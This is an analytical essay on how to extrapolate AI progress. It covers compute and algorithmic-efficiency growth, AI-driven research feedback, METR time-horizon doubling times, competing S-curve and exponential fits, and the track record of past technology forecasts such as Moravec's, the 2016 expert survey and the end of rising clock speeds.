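Data could become scarce as well, especially for jobs that few people have recorded in detail. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow very rapid progress but not prevent it.

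It is therefore plausible that the causes of progress will continue for the next two or three years, but very doubtful that they will continue for twenty. Progress beyond the next two or three years depends largely on whether better algorithms need more compute.

### If compute growth slows

Suppose training compute has been growing by a factor of 4 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 12 a year. If spending then stops growing, training compute will rise only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

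If researchers keep finding better algorithms at the same pace regardless of how large training runs are, efficiency still triples every year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year.

If all the efficiency gains depend on scale, they slow when compute growth slows. Efficiency A is then a power of training compute T, or A = T^s. Efficiency earlier grew 3 times while compute grew 4 times, so 4^s = 3 and s = ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. When compute grows only 1.4 times, efficiency grows 1.4^0.79, or about 1.3 times, and effective compute grows about 1.8 times.

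An intermediate case in the table uses Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 88%. The last column assumes that capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor, which is roughly what Ho and colleagues found for training compute.

| Case | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth over five years | Pace of capability gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 times | 250,000 times | 100% |
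| Independent algorithms | 4.2 times | 1,300 times | 58% |
| 88% scale-dependent | 2.0 times | 34 times | 28% |
| Fully scale-dependent | 1.8 times | 20 times | 24% |

Ho and colleagues' capability trend corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every five months. The doubling time would be nine months if algorithmic progress were independent of scale, and 21 months if it depended entirely on scale. Progress would continue in both cases, but a forecast based on the old five-month doubling time would soon be badly wrong.

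Assuming that progress depends entirely on scale is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If compute were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that use it better, as many university researchers already do. Mixed-integer solvers also kept improving after hardware gains became small.

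Researchers may be unable to recognise the best methods without large experiments, because an algorithm can look useless in a small test and still be better at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependence as only weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict future progress. That seems about right if compute grows more slowly for a few years, but less so if it stops growing for a decade.

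### AI that speeds up AI research

The calculations so far assume that research continues much as before. If AI systems take over more of the research, progress could be faster than it was in the past. In the most extreme case, AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no researchers or chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such an explosion is plausible once AI can do all the research. Software appears to improve faster than the research effort behind it grows, so better AI researchers could more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The main obstacles are a fixed stock of chips, which limits the number of experiments, and the time needed to train a new model, which can be months. Forethought expects more efficient algorithms to ease both.

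Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and reasoned as follows.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A 1% increase in effort therefore brings about 1% more efficiency in the long run.
2. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm.
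3. One point of capability must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%, to produce another full point through better algorithms.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Anthropic staff later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

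At 9%, one point of capability leads to about 0.6 points more, which lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total that approaches about 2.4 points. In the long run, the feedback would therefore more than double the effect of an improvement from another source, but it would fade without further growth in people or chips.

The 9% is probably too high an estimate of the feedback so far. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely exaggerated, and faster engineering does not speed up every part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point over the same range. Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers add each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An eightfold rise in research output would come close to the threshold, but more code does not necessarily mean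 more discoveries.

An experiment by METR suggests a limit on what AI systems can find by themselves. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly than the agents' did.

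AI's uneven abilities could also produce a burst of progress that stops. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and further improvements to that step save almost nothing.

The feedback seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI's measures its use of AI rather than the resulting gains.

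In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The study's superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. If growth did accelerate that much, extrapolating the historical trend would greatly underestimate progress, so an extrapolation could be too low as well as too high.

### Forecasting from the difficulty of the task

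Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should rely less on past progress. He accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do to some extent. But for tasks it cannot do at all, benchmark scores stay near zero until AI improves enough, so a straight line through them may put success decades or centuries away.

He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omitted programming, mathematics and image generation, all prominent uses of AI by 2025. An influential 2013 study of jobs had likewise assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules, an assumption that neural networks soon disproved.

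Erdil suggests starting from the resources a human brain needs. He puts its computation at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, which makes 10²⁴ operations, and the largest training runs had passed this total by 2025. AI can also get as much data as a person does for most tasks. On this view, AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

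Erdil estimates from the physical limits on computation that evolution found an algorithm for human-level intelligence with fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by 2025, and he expected this to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, that growth would cover three of the 15 powers of ten, giving a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

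The method is useful because it does not assume that future AI will resemble present AI. But the percentage depends heavily on the upper limit. If the necessary search took at most 10³⁵ operations, the same calculation would give 60% instead of 20% before the discount. The percentage also depends on Erdil's extrapolation that computing will grow a thousandfold. With only tenfold growth, the original 20% would fall to about 7%.

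## Which curve fits, and what it implies

Extrapolating a trend in computing or capability requires choosing between curves that fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Four shapes of growth

In these formulas y is the quantity that grows, t is time, and the other letters are fixed numbers.

| Shape | Formula | Time needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Twice as long as the one before |
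| Exponential | y = a × e^(rt) | Always the same, ln 2 / r |
| Hyperbolic (faster than exponential) | y = a / (t₀ − t) | Half as long as the one before; y becomes infinite at t₀ |
| S-curve (logistic) | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | Nearly constant at first, then longer and longer; y never reaches K |

In the S-curve, K is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, where y has reached half of K and starts to grow by smaller amounts. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line. A linear rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an exponential rise in task length can therefore reflect the same progress.

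Another 2025 essay by Erdil shows how much the choice of curve matters. To estimate when AI could do all work that people can do remotely, he extrapolated the revenue of NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. American wages for such work total about $7.4 trillion a year, from which he estimated $20 trillion for the world. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annual revenue had risen by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years.

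Erdil believes neither forecast. He expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling, whereas it would fall by half under linear growth and stay the same under exponential growth. Each doubling then takes roughly 1.4 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, seven doublings take about 26 years instead of seven. One of his reasons is that internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold. Chip sales are also an uncertain guide to automation, since they measure what companies spend on AI and not the work AI does for them.

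### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Long before the inflection point, the 1 in the S-curve's denominator is tiny compared with the other term, so the curve is almost exactly the exponential y = K × e^(r(t − t₀)). The S-curve falls below this exponential by a fraction y / K, which is the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential.

Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months at first and has a ceiling of 100 hours:

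| Months from inflection | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| −28 | 6.3 hours | 5.9 hours |
| −21 | 12.5 hours | 11.1 hours |
| −14 | 25 hours | 20 hours |
| −7 | 50 hours | 33 hours |
| 0 | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| +14 | 400 hours | 80 hours |

The confidence interval for a single model's horizon often extends a factor of two in each direction, and the curves don't differ by that much until the inflection point. Comparing many models helps, but fitting a slightly slower exponential can hide much of the early gap.

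According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one reason for not fitting an S-curve is that small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when the data cover only the left side of the curve. METR also reports that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a line or a hyperbola did, and that it had seen no sign of a slowdown. These results are good evidence against an inflection point well in the past, but they provide almost no evidence about whether there is a ceiling ten or a hundred times higher than today's values.

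### METR's doubling times

The seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, whose fit for 2019 to 2025 gives 207 days. They already suspected that the trend had accelerated in 2024. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it calculated the rate for three starting dates:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth over two years at the revised rate |
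|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 300-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. If the leading horizon doubles every 207 days, it would grow 12-fold in two years, to about 61 hours, or a week and a half of work. If it doubles every 89 days, it would reach nearly 1,600 hours in the same period, more than nine months of full-time work. Both forecasts assume exponential growth and use METR's data.

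The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For the revision, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. This lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made recent horizons up to 20% too long. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, so the fitted chance of success fell too slowly as tasks got longer, and for strong models it reached 50% at too long a task length. The correction affects the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. At 89 days per doubling, a horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. Lowering only the final value by 20% removes a third of one doubling, which lengthens the doubling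 time to about 93 days.

### Choosing the window afterwards

A forecaster who picks a starting date after looking at the chart can make a steady trend look faster than it is. Suppose horizons had always doubled every 207 days, or about 3.5 times in two years. If the first model in a two-year window happened to be measured at half its true horizon and the last at twice its true horizon, the measured horizons would double 5.5 times, or once every 132 days. Errors that large at both ends are unlikely in a window fixed in advance, but much more likely in the steepest of several windows.

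However, this cannot easily explain the 89 days, because errors at the two ends would have to combine to a factor of about 26. There was also an independent reason to expect a break in 2024, because developers began training models that year to reason at length before answering.

The better test is which curve best predicts data it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures of capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted later results, added one more observation and repeated. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors in predicting results up to six months ahead.

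On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. That benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect.

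The acceleration therefore seems real in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and may be weaker elsewhere. Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Accurate predictions six months ahead also don't show that a curve will be accurate for 2030.

A newer fit, in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), extends two trends, one from 2019 and one from 2023. It gives dates at which the horizon would reach a working week of 40 hours, a working year of 2,000 hours and other lengths, and calls them extrapolations that hold only if the trend continues. Going from a working week to a working year takes 5.6 doublings, which would take 1.4 years at 89 days per doubling and 3.2 years at 207 days. Following METR's rule, the fit excludes values above 16 hours because they are unreliable.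 These are the highest points on the chart, so excluding them tends to flatten the line. The uncertainty bands show only how the result varies with the selection of models, and would be wider if they included METR's choice of tasks.

### Whether doublings get easier

Some researchers expect growth to be faster than exponential. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* observes that the time horizon METR measures doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, and argues that progress is faster still on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An AI system can write tests for such a task, run them, and fix whatever fails. If it notices and corrects its mistakes reliably enough, a longer task only takes more rounds of repair. Its horizon would then have no limit, and past a certain point each doubling would be easier than the last.

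If the first doubling takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.5 / 0.1 = 35 months. Redwood Research interprets this infinity to mean that the length of a task would no longer limit what AI can do.

The evidence is suggestive but thin. In two large software projects, AI systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work almost entirely on their own, though the code was of low quality. A researcher at Redwood Research tentatively put the 50% horizon on easily checked tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026, around 20 or more times longer than on METR's tasks. A long horizon at one date does not show that growth is accelerating, which would take repeated measurements on the same kind of task. The researcher also found that AI judgement was improving much more slowly. On an AI research problem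 where progress depended on good ideas, the system did the equivalent of a few days to a little over a week of expert work.

### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani reached the opposite conclusion in *Position* (February 2026), arguing that METR's data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they wrote.

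An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so this forecast is easy to check. On METR's original tasks, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes, Grok 4 (July) 109 and GPT-5 (August) 138. A curve with its inflection point in this range in June would level off between 3.1 and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks in November, though a single model can lie above a fitted curve and its confidence interval extended below two hours.

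Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, after METR's correction. That figure comes from the revised tasks, on which o3 and GPT-5 scored higher than on the original ones, at 121 and 214 minutes respectively. Doubling these values raises the ceiling to between 4 and 7.1 hours, and Opus 4.6's horizon is still 1.7 to 3 times as long.

This measurement could be too high. METR found that other reasonable ways of relating success to task length reduce the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%, and that Opus 4.6 scores only 7 hours and 11 minutes on the tasks METR has never published. Either adjustment would bring the measurement close to the top of the range for the ceiling. But later models also exceeded that range, so the simple S-curve was wrong. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3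 hours.

The fitting method was probably one cause of the error. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so a prediction that is half the true value counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, so a prediction that is half the true value counts about 5,000 times as much for a 289-minute horizon as for a 4-minute one. Their result therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Between April and September 2025, METR measured horizons of 94 to 138 minutes for five leading models on its original tasks, and a fit dominated by such values can easily produce an inflection point from a pause of a few months.

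The blog Astral Codex Ten replied in May with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but objects to assuming that this happens just when someone does the analysis. A forecaster who expects an early plateau should be able to name the limit that will cause it. The February S-curve did not come with an explanation of what would cause its plateau.

Ge and colleagues had a second model, which the later measurements do not refute. It treats capability as the product of base ability, which comes from initial training, and reasoning ability, each with its own S-curve. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. The horizon of Opus 4.6 in February is therefore not evidence for one forecast over the other. The later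 report that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week counts somewhat against a plateau, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

They also acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, which favours models with more adjustable parameters, and theirs have more than METR's. They call the comparison with METR's model unfair because the two models use different measures of error, and they say that multiplying the two abilities is an assumption that needs much more testing. Their stated aim was to show the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They are right that exponential forecasts are fragile, since a model with a plateau matched the exponential until the middle of 2026. Forecasts of a plateau are equally fragile, and their simple S-curve held up for only weeks.

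### Chains of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem for capability that is the product of any number of components, each following an S-curve that takes off later than the one before. As long as some components are still in their early, nearly exponential phase, the product keeps growing by large factors, even after others have levelled off. Once the last component has passed its inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its maximum, so at most two doublings remain unless someone adds a new component.

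Suppose each new technique makes the time horizon 16 times longer over two years, and then another technique takes over. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so the horizon doubles every six months on average. A chart with one point every few months would show a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. If no technique follows the fifth one, growth stops after ten years, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier chart.

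The airspeed record is a real example of such a chain. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by a better one. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for another, and the record still stands. A chain can therefore end for lack of money or interest even when better technology is physically possible.

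AI has also advanced through a chain of new components. Epoch AI's two lines show one of them, reasoning models, arriving in 2024 with a jump and a steeper slope. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning before answering in 2024. The gaps between discoveries since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years.

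That sequence is weak evidence that new components will arrive ever more often, because someone looking back from 2026 remembers recent inventions in more detail. A list made in 2050 may leave out some of the latest ones. Since 2010 the average gap has been 4.7 years. If new components arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one would be about 35% over the next two years and 88% over the next ten. But this rate is based on only three gaps, and far more people and money go into the search now than in 2010. The search can also fail for decades, as it did for 43 years after 1967.

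New components are thus likely to appear within a decade, but may not appear in any particular two years. Two years without one would not necessarily stop growth, because existing components can keep improving. Steady growth over several decades requires a long series of discoveries, each large enough and early enough to replace the last.

For a trend whose causes are a complete mystery, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as the default, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. In the version it uses, the chance that a trend of age A lasts another y years is

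A / (A + y)

Most people date the present era of AI from 2019, so the trend is about seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The rule's estimates depend on the starting date, as the doubling times do. The 89-day trend began in 2024 and is 2.75 years old, which gives it a 42% chance of ending within two years. It has a 12% chance of lasting another twenty years, compared with 26% for the trend since 2019. Even these twenty-year figures are probably too high, because we partly understand what causes AI progress, and one of the causes, the growth in spending, cannot continue at its recent pace until the mid-2030s.

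## How earlier extrapolations turned out

The record of earlier extrapolations is more informative than Lindy's law, which uses only a trend's age. The record shows how often trends continued and, when they did not, how far off the forecasts were.

### Forecasting costs from past data alone

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. They measured progress by inflation-adjusted cost per unit, which misses improvements in quality, such as better pictures on television sets.

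Researchers tested forecasts by hindcasting. For each technology, they chose a past date, fitted a formula only to the data from before it, and compared the formula's predictions with the later costs. One of the six formulas fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it.

Two of the others are well known. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, is that cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of nearly every technology grew roughly exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that when one law makes a large error, the other usually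 does too, and in the same direction.

If growth in production slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues could not test this difference because their data had too few examples of production that did not grow exponentially. The good record of Moore's law therefore comes mostly from periods when the effort behind the technology kept growing, as spending on AI has so far. That record is little evidence about what happens when such growth ends, which is the important case for machine learning.

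Forecasts also became much less certain further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

### Why errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

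yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random yearly shock with standard deviation K. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost, not from a fixed trend line. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels, the model therefore predicts the usual percentage fall from the new, higher price rather than a return to the old line.

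To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest cost and added τ times the average change over the last m years. The expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, so more past data cannot reduce it. The term τ² / m comes from error in estimating the drift. It grows with the square of the forecast length, because a small error in the yearly rate compounds, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front accounts for the added uncertainty from also estimating K from the same few years.

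Solar panels have a K of about 0.15. For a forecast 20 years ahead based on 20 yearly changes, the formula gives 19/17 × (20 + 20), or 44.7. The square root is 6.7, and multiplying it by 0.15 gives 1.0. Because y is a logarithm, the typical error is a factor of e^1.0, or 2.7. With only five yearly changes, the formula gives 2 × (20 + 80), or 200, and the typical error is a factor of 8.3.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 20 yearly changes |
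|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 20 | 8.3 times | 2.7 times |

When a forecast covers as many years as the data behind it, half of the expected squared error comes from future shocks and half from misestimating the drift. When it covers four times as many years, such as a twenty-year forecast from five years of data, misestimating the drift accounts for four-fifths of it.

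Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on five yearly changes. The errors grew with forecast length much as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the typical twenty-year errors in the table to factors of roughly 20 and 4.

Their record also makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it was. They began with 66 technologies but kept only the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole series, which a forecaster at the time could not have identified. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Coal has had no long-term trend and costs about as much after inflation as it did in 1890. Even among the 53, forecasts made more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic,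 although few series were long enough to test this. Expert judgement could be worse, however. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. A line fitted to the data gives K, the measure of unpredictability, as about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If METR's time horizons followed the same relation, a doubling every seven months would be a yearly rate of 1.19, and K would be about 0.92. Six years of data would then give a five-year forecast of 380-fold growth with a typical error of a factor of 37, so growth of 10-fold or 14,000-fold would not be surprising. This is only an illustration, since task length is not a cost and no technology in the sample improved that fast. But an error of that size equals only about three years of progress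 at the forecast rate. If a fast trend continues, a forecast based on it can therefore give a fair idea of when a level will be reached, even if it is badly wrong about the level on a given date.

### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel's fastest Pentium ran at 100 megahertz in 1994, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz at the end of 2004. That is a 38-fold increase, or a doubling every 1.9 years. Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2024 peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, whereas another twenty years of growth at the earlier rate would have brought the speed to almost 5,500 gigahertz.

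The number of transistors kept rising after clock speeds levelled off, from about a hundred million in a desktop processor of 2004 to tens of billions in some processors twenty years later. The two had risen together because smaller transistors could run on a lower voltage, which let engineers raise the clock speed without making each square millimetre of the chip much hotter. By the early 2000s, transistors had begun to leak so much current when switched off that engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further. Faster clocks then produced more heat than anyone could remove cheaply, so manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip instead.

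Past clock speeds gave no sign that their growth would stall, but data on chip heat did. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if nothing changed. A forecaster who knew this could have identified heat as a threat to the trend in clock speed. Predicting the date would have been harder, since Intel itself planned a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 until it cancelled the chip in October 2004.

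The stall also affected some programs much more than others. Programs that must run one step at a time stopped getting their regular gains in speed. Neural networks consist largely of calculations that many processors can do at the same time, so they continued to benefit from the extra transistors. An extrapolation of "computer power" made in 2004 would therefore have been right for some programs and wrong for others.

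### Sudden jumps

Trends can also break upwards. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new invention that takes it to 800 brings 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

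Ten events produced a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. On average, a trend had one of these jumps every thousand years, or about a 2% chance in any given twenty years. That figure is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends in which it expected to find jumps. Large jumps were rare, but on average they supplied 14% of a trend's total progress.

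Forecasters could have foreseen some sudden jumps by watching a different measure. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster gradually, but their speed did not count towards the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. Benchmark scores that stay near zero until AI improves enough can seem to jump in the same way.

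Jumps often came with a new rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a discovery in 1987. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If the link is real, the combination Epoch AI found in 2024, when reasoning models brought both a jump and faster progress, is fairly common in the history of technology.

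Whether an event counts as a jump can depend on which curve is fitted to the data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic. The hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential, fitted more than two centuries of data on the Royal Navy's largest ships well, and extrapolating it implied ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s. Instead, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*.

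The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in image labelling, though that trend covered just two years of results.

### Moravec's hardware forecast

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match the human brain. He extrapolated the falling price of computing and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030.

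The hardware arrived earlier than predicted. Japan's Earth Simulator exceeded 10 trillion operations a second in 2002, and by 2020 so did graphics cards that cost less than $1,000. But in 2010 no supercomputer came close to doing everything a person can do.

Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind. Building one also requires a suitable program, and his trend could not predict when researchers would find it. If the program has to be trained, training can take far more computing than running it. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. A computer doing 10 trillion operations a second could run the finished model easily but would need more than 300 years to train it.

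Moravec's extrapolation was still useful. Neural networks did begin to improve quickly once computing became cheap enough, which would have surprised someone who had ignored hardware more than it surprised Moravec. The hardware trend made new abilities possible by a certain date but did not determine when they would appear. Any forecast that predicts human-level AI by comparing training compute with the brain has the same limitation.

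### Milestones in the 2016 survey

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks. Their median dates included about 2022 for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, 2024 for translating as well as an amateur translator, 2026 for writing a high-school essay that would get good grades, and about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian university students.

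The first two dates were about right or somewhat late. The laundry date was too early, since no robot could do laundry to that standard in 2022, and the Putnam date was far too late. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, in which the best human score was 90. The company tested its own model on problems that were already public, but even with a large allowance for this, the forecast was about two decades too late.

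Patrick Levermore scored the milestones in 2023 and concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The researchers scored 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. They would have scored worse if all their forecast times had been 1.5 times longer or shorter.

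A forecast's score depends on how strictly the judge reads the questions. For StarCraft II, a strategy game, the milestone was to beat the best players at least half the time using a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, three years before the median forecast date. But it received data from the game instead of video and was not clearly better than the best players, so a strict judge would say it missed the milestone.

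The survey also counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could have built the system within a year, even if none did. One could therefore argue that AlphaStar counts, because DeepMind could have removed the remaining differences. This standard also makes many failures impossible to prove, since the lack of a laundry robot may only mean that no laboratory thought one worth the money. Results for translation, essays and the Putnam are much clearer, and the researchers' forecasts for these were more often too late than too early.

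### Panels and benchmark scores

Later tournaments used questions that were easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers forecasts made in 2022 by 169 subject experts and superforecasters. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

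| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in some technologies, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also at least 30 times the actual amount.

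Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. This gives limited support to extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and AI scores do not fit either description.

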